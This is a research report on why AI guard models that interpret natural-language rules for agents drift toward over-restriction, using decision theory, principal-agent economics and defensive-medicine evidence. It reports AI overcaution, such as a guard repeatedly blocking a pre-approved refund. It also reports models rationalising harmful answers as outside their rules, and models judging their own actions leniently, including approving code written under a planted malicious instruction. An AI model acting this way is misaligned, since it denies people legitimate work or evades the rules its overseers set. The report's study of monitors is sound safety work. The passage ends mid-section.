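# Over-restriction in AI models that interpret rules under unequal blame

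## What rule-interpreting models do and how they can err

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending emails, editing files, issuing refunds and running commands on a computer. The organization that runs an agent usually wants to limit those actions, and it often writes the limits in ordinary language, as it would for an employee. In some systems, a second language model, called the interpreter, reads the rule and each proposed action and decides whether the rule allows it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a check of this kind as the default setting on several plans of the company's coding agent.

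An interpreter can allow an action that the rule forbids, or block one that the rule allows. A leak of customer records harms identifiable people on a known date, while a blocked email mostly just annoys someone. If developers penalize an interpreter for harmful approvals but seldom for needless denials, they encourage it to forbid too much. This concern depends on three conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold: the penalties are unequal, the inequality changes the interpreter's decisions, and the extra denials do more harm than they prevent.

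### Rules that code cannot apply

Ordinary software can enforce many rules, such as a $200 refund limit, which only requires comparing two numbers. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that relies on formal checks of this kind, verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It rejects malformed instructions and attempts to cancel a flight that has already departed. It also blocks calls to tools whose effects it cannot model, such as general shell commands, and these made up 13% of the calls it stopped in one set of attack tests. Such a guard would be safe but of little use for an agent whose daily work consists of shell commands.

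Other rules are hard to turn into code because of their wording. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that general words have a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt", an account that *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies to legal AI. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. Rules with such a penumbra are called open-textured. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) recounts Hart's view that judges have to use discretion in the doubtful cases, guided by the social context and the rule's goals, and that each decision becomes a precedent that narrows later readings.

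Suppose an agent that helps with a company's bookkeeping must follow the rule "do not send customer data outside the company without good reason". It is about to email an invoice with a customer's name on it to the company's accountant, who works at an outside firm. On a literal reading, the rule forbids the email, because a name is customer data, the accountant is outside the company and nobody has written down a reason. A purposive reading allows the email, because the rule is presumably meant to keep customers' details away from people who have no business with them, and the accountant needs invoices to do the books.

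Most people would side with the purposive reading here, and the rest of the example treats it as correct. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models treat requests to get around rules, has a category for acts that break the letter of a rule but not its spirit, for instance because the rule's authors never considered the scenario. Reading a rule by its purpose can also restrict the agent more than the wording does. A spreadsheet of purchases with the names removed might fall outside the literal meaning of "customer data" but still let a rival identify the customers.

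Psychologists and legal scholars have tested people on the same split between text and purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes one vignette in which a guest wears brand-new shoes into an apartment where shoes are banned to keep the floor clean. People rely on both the letter and the spirit of such rules. Earlier studies found that language models' verdicts correlated very highly with human ones, but the test material had been on the open web before the models' training data ended.

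Models can disagree about how to apply vague rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on real chatbot conversations, using 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. The correct reading of a vague rule is therefore sometimes disputed, and anyone counting an interpreter's errors has to choose a reading first.

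### What goes in and what comes out

The guard in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) receives the user's request, the policy, a description of the tool, the visible state of the environment and the proposed tool call, which is the exact instruction the agent would issue. For the invoice, that would be "send email" with an address and an attachment. The guard returns one of five levels: pass, monitor, verify, modify or block. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), the checker also receives up to 20 earlier steps and can only allow or block. A block ends the agent's run. Invalid answers, errors and timeouts also count as blocks, so the system defaults to denial when the checker reaches no verdict.

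OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewer in the company's Codex coding agent, states that after a timeout the agent receives a notice that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The reviewer returns a written rationale with each decision, and after a denial the agent can use it to look for a safer route.

An interpreter can also err because developers left something out of its input. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that engineers strip the agent's own prose from the interpreter's input so that the agent cannot argue its way to an approval. When they tried a version without the user's messages, the interpreter blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. In the invoice case, an interpreter that never received the message "please get last month's invoices to our accountant" would have only a customer's name, an attachment and an outside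 address to go on. If it denied the action on that basis, the cause would be the missing request that made the action legitimate, not blame. A count of denials alone cannot separate that cause from excessive caution.

### Four outcomes

Suppose that in a second case the agent wants to send the same invoice to an address from an unsolicited email whose sender claims to be the accountant. The rule forbids this on either reading. Together the two cases give four possible outcomes.

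| | The interpreter approves | The interpreter denies |
|---|---|---|
| **Invoice to the real accountant** (the rule allows it) | Right approval: the accountant can do the books | Wrongful denial: the accountant waits, or an employee sends the invoice by hand |
| **Invoice to the impostor** (the rule forbids it) | Wrongful approval: a stranger has the customer's details | Right denial: the invoice stays in the company |

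Research papers usually call the two errors false positives and false negatives, but they differ on which answer counts as positive. This report counts blocking as positive, so a wrongful denial is a false positive and a wrongful approval is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the interpreter blocks. Anthropic uses the same convention for auto mode. Some papers instead count approval, or compliance with the rule, as positive. In those papers, a false positive is a wrongful approval, such as the invoice that reaches the impostor, and the false-positive rate does not measure wrongful denials.

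*TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents under conversational attack, describes a correct and a wrongful denial by the same guard. In one episode, a user asked for loyalty points from a receipt that wasn't hers, and the guard blocked the credit because no lookup had tied the receipt to her. In another, the store's records held a pre-approved entry for a customer's refund. The guard acknowledged the entry but still blocked the refund three times, on the ground that the policy required proof of a completed claim review. The agent eventually transferred the customer to a human, and the refund was never issued.

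Actions that resemble dangerous ones seem especially likely to be wrongly blocked. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a guard that checks an agent's steps one at a time, and manually reviews all 575 of the guard's errors on a set of fixed benchmarks. Of these, 307 were false positives. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of the false positives, and in another 25.7% the agent had received something suspicious but handled it safely. An email to an outside accountant would fit the larger group. These percentages break down the false positives by type, but don't measure how often the guard blocks a legitimate action.

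### The stake in finishing the task

The usual reason for having a second model interpret the rule is that the verdict affects whether the agent can complete its task. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because training optimizes the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Letting the agent interpret the rule itself would save time and money, and the agent already has the context.

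Experiments show that such a stake can bias how a model reads a rule. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on written constitutions that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded the resulting models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. The models learned to answer, and before 92% of their harmful answers they argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply. In one case, a model called a shiv "just a small weapon". The original model, given the same reward training without the constitution, argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Training on the rules slowed the bad behavior at first but did not prevent it, and seems to have made the models more likely to make excuses for it. The experiment rewarded rule-breaking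 directly, which is a harsher pressure than a reward for finishing ordinary work, so it does not show how often this happens in practice. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, observed similar rationalizing in a model that received its rules in the prompt after training had rewarded the opposite behavior.

A model may also judge its own actions leniently when no reward is involved. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' ratings of actions in a fresh context with their ratings of the same actions inside a conversation where the model appeared to have just taken them. Ratings were more favorable inside the conversation. In one coding test, where the model had followed a planted malicious instruction, it was five times more likely to approve the resulting code inside the conversation. Explicitly telling the model that it had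 written the code made little difference. The remedy may therefore be simple, since a separate call to the same model, with the action in a new context, avoids most of the problem. The test cases were fairly simple, so the size of the effect in long real tasks is uncertain.

An interpreter is disinterested if it gains nothing when the agent's task succeeds. It then has no incentive to find excuses for the agent, but it also has no incentive to avoid wrongful denials unless its developers add one. An agent rewarded for finishing does have that incentive, because a wrongful denial makes its task fail, as when an invoice does not go out. If developers penalize the interpreter only for wrongful approvals, its incentives all favor denial.

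Judges with no stake in the outcome are not necessarily strict, and can even be lax. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on whether chatbot conversations broke any of 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, verdicts differed significantly when the model received the whole list rather than the one rule, and almost all the shifts were toward leniency. For instance, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that a reply recommending melatonin for a ten-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57.

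### Where blame enters

A push toward denial therefore needs a source, and the source considered here is blame. Blame means whatever makes an error count against the interpreter, and the word does not imply that a model feels anything. The blame ratio is the penalty for a wrongful approval divided by the penalty for a wrongful denial.

Developers can set that ratio in training. A reward scheme that deducts ten points for a missed violation and one point for a blocked legitimate email sets it at ten to one. Labels also set the ratio, though less visibly. If annotators mark every doubtful case as a violation to be safe, the model learns their caution as if it were the meaning of the rule. To reduce its false positives, *StepGuard* proposes training on more examples of sensitive actions that someone had explicitly authorized.

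A prompt can also introduce unequal blame, even in a few words. Anthropic ends the instructions for auto mode's fast first filter with the direction to "err on the side of blocking". An operator can quickly reverse such an instruction without retraining the model. Developers can revise even a long policy this way with gpt-oss-safeguard, a content classification model that OpenAI built to take the entire written policy as an input.

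Operators also adjust these models after something has gone wrong. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehavior, with entries such as an engineer's access token uploaded to a computing cluster, and it tuned auto mode's classifier to the kinds of behavior for which it had specific examples. A log like that is unlikely to include wrongful denials, such as an invoice that a model refused to send. Operators do sometimes make the models more permissive. Anthropic's configuration guide explains how to list trusted code repositories, storage and domains so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. Complaints about wrongful denials evidently have some effect, at least where the people affected can reach those who control the settings.

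### Three meanings of drift

The claim that interpreters "drift" toward restriction can mean that their approval threshold falls. This threshold is the highest probability of a violation at which an interpreter still approves. If an interpreter estimates an 8% chance that the invoice email breaks the rule, it approves the email at a threshold of 20%. If heavier blame lowers the threshold to 5%, it denies the same email, even though its reading of the rule hasn't changed.

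Drift can also make the rule cover more. For example, "customer data" might come to include any document that names a customer, and "good reason" might come to mean only a reason written into the request. The estimated chance of a violation might then rise from 8% to 90%, which would lead to a denial under either threshold. When a narrow and a broad reading gave opposite verdicts, all five models that He and colleagues tested tended on average to favor the broad one. In that experiment, a "broad" reading follows the rule's purpose, which is what permits the invoice, so the result is not evidence of strictness.

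The refund case in *TACT-Bench* shows how hard it can be to tell a lower threshold for blocking from a wider reading of the rule. The guard accepted the pre-approval but asked for more. It may have applied a lower threshold, requiring near-certainty before any refund, or a wider reading, treating the claim review as a separate condition that pre-approval could not satisfy. Its stated reason fits the wider reading better but may not reflect what produced the decision.

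Finally, drift can mean a change over successive versions of an interpreter. An operator who adds a rule or makes the prompt stricter after every incident may make the system deny slightly more requests each time, either because its threshold for denial drops or because it reads the rules more restrictively. Detecting this requires running the same cases through several versions.

An interpreter that has drifted in any of these ways is not necessarily over-restrictive. Over-restriction means denying more than the harm ratio justifies, where the harm ratio is the actual harm from a wrongful approval divided by the actual harm from a wrongful denial. If a leaked invoice costs the company $5,000 in legal advice and apologies, and a blocked one costs $50 of a clerk's time, the ratio is 100, and it is worth blocking many legitimate emails to stop one leak. A false-positive rate, whether high or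 low, cannot by itself show whether a model is over-restrictive, because it does not measure the harm from each kind of error. That harm can also change from day to day. Blocking the same invoice may cost far more than $50 the day before a tax deadline.

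## How unequal blame moves the approval threshold in theory

Decision theory relates both the harm ratio and the blame ratio to the approval threshold. It assumes that an interpreter estimates the chance of a violation and then gives whichever answer has the lower expected loss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states this rule for classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) when some errors are worse than others. The answer with the lower expected loss may be less likely to be correct. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

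The theory takes unequal penalties as given and predicts their effects.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that an action breaks the rule, c_A the cost of a wrongful approval and c_D the cost of a wrongful denial. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. An approval is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_A. A denial is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_D. Approval is the cheaper answer when

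p × c_A < (1 − p) × c_D,

which rearranges to

p < c_D / (c_A + c_D).

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. It equals 1/(1 + R), where R is c_A divided by c_D, so it depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive the same formula for factories deciding whether a production process is good enough to approve.

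If the email sends the invoice to the accountant on the day before the tax deadline, a leak would still cost the company $5,000, but blocking a legitimate email would now cost $500 in late fees. The harm ratio is therefore 10, and the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. If the interpreter puts the chance of a violation at 8%, the expected cost is $400 for approving and $460 for denying, so it should approve.

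Now suppose that the interpreter's developers deduct 100 points for a wrongful approval and one point for a wrongful denial. This blame ratio of 100 gives a threshold of 1/101, or 1.0%. The expected penalty is 8 points for approving the same email and 0.92 for denying it, so the interpreter denies it, which leaves the company $60 worse off on average.

If wrongful denials carry no penalty, the threshold is zero. An interpreter that minimized its expected penalty would then deny every action that had any chance of being a violation, which under a vaguely worded rule means practically every action. Elkan treats this as a degenerate case, in which the best policy is to flag everything because wrongly flagging an item is penalized no more than correctly clearing it.

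The damage from a low threshold depends on how many cases fall between it and the right threshold. Suppose the interpreter reviews 1,000 outgoing emails and estimates the chance that each breaks the rule at 0.5% for 600 of them, 5% for 300 and 60% for 100. If these estimates are accurate, the three groups contain 3, 15 and 60 violations. The table uses the costs from the day before the deadline.

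| Blame ratio | Threshold | Emails denied | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (equal to the harm ratio) | 9.1% | 100 | 40 | 18 | $110,000 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 400 | 325 | 3 | $177,500 |
| Denials are free | 0% | 1,000 | 922 | 0 | $461,000 |

Raising the blame ratio from 10 to 100 prevents 15 leaks but blocks 285 more legitimate emails, and total harm rises by $67,500. The whole difference comes from the 300 emails in the middle group. An interpreter that rated every email either below 1% or above 10% would make the same decisions under both ratios. Jiang and Yang also found in simulations that adjusting for unequal costs mostly affects decisions near the cutoff. Unequal blame therefore affects decisions under open-textured rules more, because the wording of those rules leaves more cases in doubt.

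### Better information reduces both errors

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the interpreter has to get better at telling legitimate actions from forbidden ones.

Suppose the company gives the interpreter a list of the outside firms it works with. The interpreter can now sort the same 1,000 emails into 920 that look safe, of which 8 are violations, and 80 that look dangerous, of which 70 are violations. At a threshold of 9.1%, it makes 10 wrongful denials and 8 wrongful approvals, compared with 40 and 18 without the list, and the harm falls from $110,000 to $45,000. A blame ratio of 100 now leads to the same decisions as a ratio of 10, because the safe-looking emails have a 0.87% chance of being violations, which is below the 1.0% threshold as well.

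In Jiang and Yang's factory example, the margin a factory should require depends on both uncertainty and unequal costs. A factory typically measures 20 to 50 parts and calculates a quality score for the process. If the true quality is exactly at the required level, the score passes about half the time by chance. The factory should therefore demand a score that beats the required level by the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) times a number that depends on the cost ratio. Under their approximation, that number is about 1.3 for a cost ratio of 10 and about 2.3 for a ratio of 100. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a factory could keep the same margin at the higher ratio by measuring about three times as many parts.

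An interpreter that lacks the user's messages or a list of known recipients is like a factory with a small sample. If it is blamed heavily for approvals, it will deny many requests. Developers could fix much of this by supplying the missing information rather than changing the penalties.

### What denials leave unknown

The calculations above assume that the interpreter's probabilities are accurate. In practice, an interpreter or its developers have to learn them from past cases, which are a skewed sample. The company may find out if the interpreter approves an email that turns out to be a leak, but when it denies an email, nobody learns whether sending it would have been harmless.

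*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) defines a learning problem of this kind. The learner accepts or rejects items one at a time and gets feedback only on those it accepts, much as a person has to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good.

One-sided feedback also makes interpreters hard to evaluate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the "selective labels problem", in which the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. If an old interpreter blocked every email to outside accountants, we can't tell from its logs whether a more permissive successor would be right to approve them.

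Suppose that 2% of the company's emails to outside accountants break the rule, well under the 9.1% threshold. The interpreter approves the first five, and one of them is a leak. If it estimates the violation rate from this record alone, it gets 20% and denies the sixth email. Denied emails provide no outcomes to learn from, so the estimate stays at 20% and the interpreter denies every later email too. With a true rate of 2%, at least one violation turns up among the first five emails about 10% of the time, so a company with dozens of such categories should expect the interpreter to block a few of them permanently in this way.

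The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If a risky category looked safe at first, the interpreter would keep approving it, leaks would come to light, and its risk estimate would rise. One-sided feedback therefore favors denial even if the developers set the blame ratio equal to the harm ratio.

Heavier blame for violations makes an interpreter more likely to get stuck refusing a category it should approve. Suppose a category's true violation rate is 0.5%, low enough to approve at a threshold of either 9.1% or 1.0%, and the interpreter again relies on its raw record. At the 9.1% threshold, a first violation stops approvals only if it comes within the first ten, which happens about 5% of the time. At the 1.0% threshold, a first violation anywhere in the first 100 approvals stops them, which happens 39% of the time. A more careful learner would start from a reasonable estimate and give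 less weight to a single early violation, so it would get stuck less often.

Real feedback is less one-sided than this. An employee whose invoice doesn't go out may complain or send it by hand, which shows the denial was a mistake. Wrongful approvals can also go unnoticed, since a stranger who receives a customer's details has no reason to tell the company, and unnoticed leaks make a category look safer than it is. Most interpreters also don't update after every case. Their developers gather examples for the next version, so the bias enters through those examples.

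### Checking a random sample of denials

The usual remedy for one-sided feedback is to find out what would have happened if some of the rejected cases had been approved. An operator can approve a random sample of the actions that the interpreter would have denied, or have an independent reviewer assess them.

Nearly all known learning methods for apple tasting rely on randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2025) presents the first widely applicable method that doesn't, and proves that its mistakes grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number of cases. If the number of cases goes from 10,000 to a million, the bound on mistakes grows about twelvefold. The proof assumes that at least one of the candidate rules fits every correct answer, which poorly describes open-textured rules, where competent reviewers may disagree. With or without randomness, a learner has to accept some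 doubtful items, because it learns nothing from the ones it rejects.

Approving a sample can be cheap or very expensive. Suppose the company approves 100 emails from a category in which the interpreter estimates that 20% are leaks. If the true rate is 2%, two will be leaks, at a cost of $10,000, but the other 98 will arrive on time and save $49,000. If the true rate is 20%, the company will lose $100,000 to leaks and save only $40,000. It doesn't know beforehand which rate is true. For an action such as deleting records, even one wrong approval may be unacceptable.

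Independent review avoids that gamble. If a person can check an email for $20, reviewing 100 emails costs $2,000. The reviewer should find about 2 violations if the true rate is 2% and about 20 if it is 20%, a difference that is easy to see. Lower rates need larger samples, so the company would have to review several hundred emails to distinguish a category with a 0.5% rate from one with a 2% rate. Even 500 emails would contain only two or three violations at 0.5% and about ten at 2%.

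The company has to review a random sample of denials. If it reviews only denials that drew complaints, it will learn about the users who complain, and an impostor who wants an invoice might complain more than a busy accountant. The reviewers also need different incentives from the interpreter's. Reviewers who would be blamed for a leaked invoice, but not for confirming a needless denial, are likely to confirm most denials.

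### Officials who avoid complaints

Economists study human officials with principal-agent models, in which a principal delegates decisions to an agent that knows more about each case but has its own interests. These models help explain how penalties become unequal when people punish the errors they can see.

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who decides whether a client gets a benefit, such as an immigration permit. All clients want the benefit, whether or not they deserve it. They complain if the official wrongly denies it, but not if she wrongly grants it. She is penalized if an investigation finds that she made a mistake. Because denials bring complaints, she is tempted to approve too much, which is the opposite of over-restriction.

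Suppose that her information about a client is right 80% of the time and that her superiors investigate every complaint. If she denies a client who seems undeserving, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong and will be penalized. If she approves the client, there is an 80% chance that she is wrong, but her superiors will find out only if they audit that approval. Honest denial is therefore worthwhile for her only if they audit at least 25% of approvals, since 80% of 25% is 20%. In one version of the model, where the cost of investigating rises with the square of its intensity, the efficient audit rate is only 20%. That is too low to keep her honest, and Prendergast shows that the efficient rate in this version is always too low, however good her information is.

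If her superiors still want her to put effort into her decisions, their best response is to ignore some justified complaints and audit approvals more often. Both measures hurt clients, who get the benefit less often than they would if efficient oversight were enough to keep officials honest. An organization whose officials are tempted to say yes can therefore deny the benefit too often.

Critics can also have their own interests. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who can be tough or generous toward a utility company. The company knows its true costs and can publicize the regulator's mistakes. The regulator wants to make good decisions but also wants future employers to think well of her. If the company publicizes only the mistakes that come from being tough, regulators who are bad at judging costs will sometimes be generous even when their information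 favors being tough, to keep their errors hidden. Better-informed regulators still follow the evidence, because they are right more often than outsiders expect and so don't lose from scrutiny.

In the same model, the regulator is biased toward toughness if only generous mistakes become public, but not if all mistakes do or none do. The bias also requires that she care enough about her reputation relative to making the right decision.

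An interpreter is usually in the position of the regulator whose generous mistakes become public, since leaks are easier to notice than needless denials. Prendergast doesn't analyze that situation, but his arithmetic also works in reverse. Suppose that an interpreter is right 80% of the time, that operators discover every wrongful approval, and that both errors carry the same penalty once discovered. The interpreter then does better by denying actions it believes are allowed, unless operators audit at least 25% of its denials. The required audit rate is about 5% for an interpreter that is right 95% of the time and about 1% for one that is right 99% of the time. If the penalty for a wrongful denial were only a tenth of the penalty for a wrongful approval, these rates would need to be ten times higher, and even auditing every denial would not be enough for the 80% interpreter.

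The blame ratio therefore has to include the chance that each error is discovered. If a company punishes both errors equally but discovers 90% of its leaks and 9% of its needless denials, its effective blame ratio is 10.

Leaver's reputational motive applies to the people who choose a language model's labels and penalties, though not directly to the model, which has no career. An engineer who has to explain leaks to the board, but never late invoices, has the same reason to be strict as a regulator whose critics publicize only her generous mistakes.

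Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose using a system's errors to look for this kind of self-interest. A system may make far more wrongful denials than wrongful approvals because society prefers that balance, because wrongful approvals are more visible to the decision-maker's overseers, or because approvals cost the decision-maker money while other people get the benefits. Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers should normally have to justify a lopsided pattern and disclose enough for outsiders to check the justification.

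One of Cofone and Strandburg's examples is PredPol, crime-prediction software that was wrong more than 99% of the time by one count. They say this is because police departments complain when the software misses a crime but not when it raises a false alarm, and the people it wrongly flags have no say. This is plausible, but crimes at any given place and time are rare, so even a well-designed system would raise many false alarms.

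### When unequal penalties are right

Unequal penalties are often correct, which is the main objection to worrying about unequal blame. Suppose an agent asks to delete the only copy of a company's accounts. A wrongful approval would be irreversible, while a wrongful denial would mean someone had to spend a minute confirming the request. With a harm ratio of 10,000, the threshold is 0.01%, and an interpreter that blocks almost every such request is behaving correctly. Criminal law openly accepts a similar imbalance. As Cofone and Strandburg note, its principle is that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person.

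The objection holds if the blame ratio equals the harm ratio. An interpreter that minimizes its penalties uses a threshold of 1/(1 + blame ratio), whereas the company's best threshold is 1/(1 + harm ratio). When the ratios are equal, heavy penalties for wrongful approvals do no damage, even if they lead to many denials. The interpreter is over-restrictive if the blame ratio is higher than the harm ratio, and approves too much if it is lower. A blame ratio of 100 was exactly right on an ordinary day, when a blocked invoice cost $50, but ten times too high on the day before the tax deadline.

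A single blame ratio can't fit cases with different stakes. Elkan illustrates this with a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore approve a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is below about 23%, but a $1,000 payment only if the chance is below about 4%. A system with one fixed threshold would refuse too many small payments, approve too many large ones, or both. An interpreter has the same problem if it applies one threshold both to emailing a single customer's name and to uploading the whole customer database.

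The harm ratio should already account for rare disasters, so they don't justify setting the blame ratio above it. If 1% of invoice leaks led to a lawsuit costing $1 million, the average cost of a leak would rise from $5,000 to about $15,000. Before the tax deadline, the harm ratio would then be 30 and the threshold 3.2%. The interpreter should therefore deny the email with an 8% chance of a violation, because the expected harm is greater than it first seemed.

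Estimating the harm from wrongful denials requires the same care, because an agent's task may involve many checked actions. At the 9.1% threshold in the table above, the interpreter blocks 4.3% of legitimate emails. If a task takes 20 legitimate actions and each is blocked independently at that rate, the agent completes all 20 without a wrongful denial only 41% of the time. At the 1.0% threshold, the interpreter blocks 35% of legitimate emails, and the agent would complete all 20 about once in 6,000 attempts. A block causes only a short delay if the agent can ask a person and carry on, but it can waste all the earlier work if it ends the run.

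The right threshold also depends on whose losses count. Cofone and Strandburg describe a lender whose scoring algorithm rejects many people who would have repaid, because the lender is so anxious to avoid defaults. They suggest that this caution may suit some kinds of credit but not student loans, where society gains from the education. Similarly, a software company that sells an interpreter may take the blame for every leak, while every needless denial harms its customers. The penalties it chooses could accurately reflect its own losses but be wrong for everyone else.

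Nobody knows the harm ratio exactly, and reasonable people could put the cost of a leaked invoice at $1,000 or $20,000. If a blocked invoice costs $500, these estimates imply thresholds of 33% and 2.4%. A developer can argue for a strict threshold within that range, but not for assigning no cost to wrongful denials, because that would set the threshold at zero, which no plausible estimate of the harm supports.

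### Where language models may not fit the theory

The formula assumes that the interpreter accurately estimates a probability and weighs it against the blame for each kind of error. A language model that reads a rule and answers "allow" or "block" need not do any of this. Training that penalizes errors reinforces any behavior that lowers the penalty on the training examples, and weighing probabilities against blame is only one such behavior.

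Elkan warns that the naive Bayesian classifier, a simple and standard statistical method, usually ranks cases in the right order but tends to give probability estimates too close to 0 or 1. He advises choosing the threshold by testing on data rather than taking it from the formula. If a language model is similarly overconfident, few of its estimates will fall between thresholds of 1.0% and 9.1%, so changing the blame ratio may have little effect on its decisions.

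The mix of training examples can also make an interpreter stricter without any explicit penalty. Developers may train an interpreter on equal numbers of violations and legitimate actions, even though only 2% of the actions it will see in use are violations. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the probabilities when this proportion changes. Under the formula, an 80% estimated probability of a violation, based on the balanced training set, becomes 7.5% in use, which is low enough to approve at a 9.1% threshold. An interpreter that didn't make this correction would deny the action. Elkan also shows that, for a classifier with a 50% threshold, keeping only a tenth of the legitimate examples should have the same effect as lowering the threshold to 9.1%. He then argues that changing the proportions has little effect on two standard families of classifiers, so language models may not follow the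 formula either.

Penalties might also make a model read the rule more broadly without changing its threshold. Telling such a model about the tax deadline would make no difference, because it would be almost certain that the accountant's email was a violation. A model that had only lowered its threshold should become more willing to approve when the stated harm of a denial goes up. Experiments can look for this difference by varying the harms stated to model judges.

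Instructions in a prompt match the formula even less closely. "Err on the side of blocking" doesn't specify a ratio, so a model could respond as if the ratio were 2 or 1,000. Even a prompt that gives numbers may not help if the model can't turn them into a threshold.

The formula gives the threshold an ideal interpreter would use, but a real one may start with a different threshold. The judges that Liao and colleagues tested became more lenient when given a long list of rules, although nobody had rewarded them for approving anything. Suppose an interpreter acts as if its threshold were 30% when the harm ratio implies 9.1%. If training with a blame ratio of 100 lowered it only to 9%, the excessive penalty would have improved its decisions.

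## Evidence from human institutions that are blamed for approvals

Doctors, drug regulators and social media companies make decisions in which one kind of error can bring much more blame than the other. Researchers can use data on these decisions to check parts of the theory on people. A language model has no career to protect, but blame can still affect it through the people who train, prompt and replace it.

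### Military patients who cannot sue

A patient whose doctor misses a tumor may sue, but few patients sue over an unnecessary scan. Extra care that doctors provide for fear of lawsuits is called defensive medicine. It is hard to measure because patients in the same place usually have the same right to sue. Some researchers have studied caps on the damages a patient can win, but *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* points out that it is unclear how much these partial reforms change doctors' sense of risk.

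*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies a setting where doctors face no risk of a malpractice suit from some patients. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), active-duty members of the US military cannot sue for malpractice if military doctors treat them in a hospital on a base. Family members and retirees can sue over care in the same hospital, and everyone can sue over care in a civilian one.

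To separate the effect of lawsuits from other differences between military and civilian hospitals, Frakes and Gruber measured the difference in care between service members treated on and off base, then subtracted the same difference among patients who could sue in both places. The records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less hospital care and 22% less diagnostic testing.

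The study also used hospital closures because patients partly choose where they go, which could distort the comparison. Frakes and Gruber's *Online Appendix* lists 15 military hospitals that closed during the period. The closures moved many service members into civilian hospitals, where they could sue, and their care became 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients in the area.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In the appendix, the estimated reduction is 2% to 4% for conditions that can't wait, and 4% to 13% when the sample includes children and people over 60. The gap persists in comparisons between patients of the same doctor, which suggests that doctors adjust to each patient. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive".

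Blame in this study varied for reasons that had little to do with how ill the patients were, so the study is good evidence that unequal blame changes decisions. The trade site RevCycleIntelligence reported that the effect was stronger in states that don't cap damages for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering, which suggests that more blame produces more caution.

The study offers weaker evidence that the caution was excessive. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that patients who couldn't sue died or returned to hospital more often. But service members are healthier than most people, and in the whole sample, patients died within 90 days of only about 0.5% of admissions. Missed diagnoses might harm frailer patients more.

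Defensive doctors mostly do more, such as ordering extra scans, whereas an over-restrictive interpreter stops an agent from doing something. The interpreter's nearest equivalent to an extra scan is a demand for more proof, such as the completed claim review that one guard required before it would allow a refund. A scan also gives the doctor information, which can reduce both kinds of error. An interpreter that can only allow or block can't gather more information, so the same caution would have to make it deny more requests.

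The 5% figure does not apply to language models. Doctors have professional standards and patients who want to get better, and these may limit how much fear of a lawsuit affects their decisions. NBER also notes that military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, which may affect how many tests they order. A model has only the restraints its developers build in. Doctors also know which patients can sue, while a model can treat risky and safe cases differently only if its training or its input distinguishes them. If its developers fear leaks in one kind of case and respond with a general instruction to be careful, the model may become stricter in every kind of case.

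### One standard for mild and deadly diseases

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs, based mostly on clinical trials. To limit wrongful approvals, the convention is that a drug that doesn't work should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. Companies limit wrongful denials by enrolling enough patients to give an effective drug a good chance of passing, usually about 80%.

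In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which approval standard would do the least harm to patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper with the same title sets out the method for 25 leading causes of early death in the United States.

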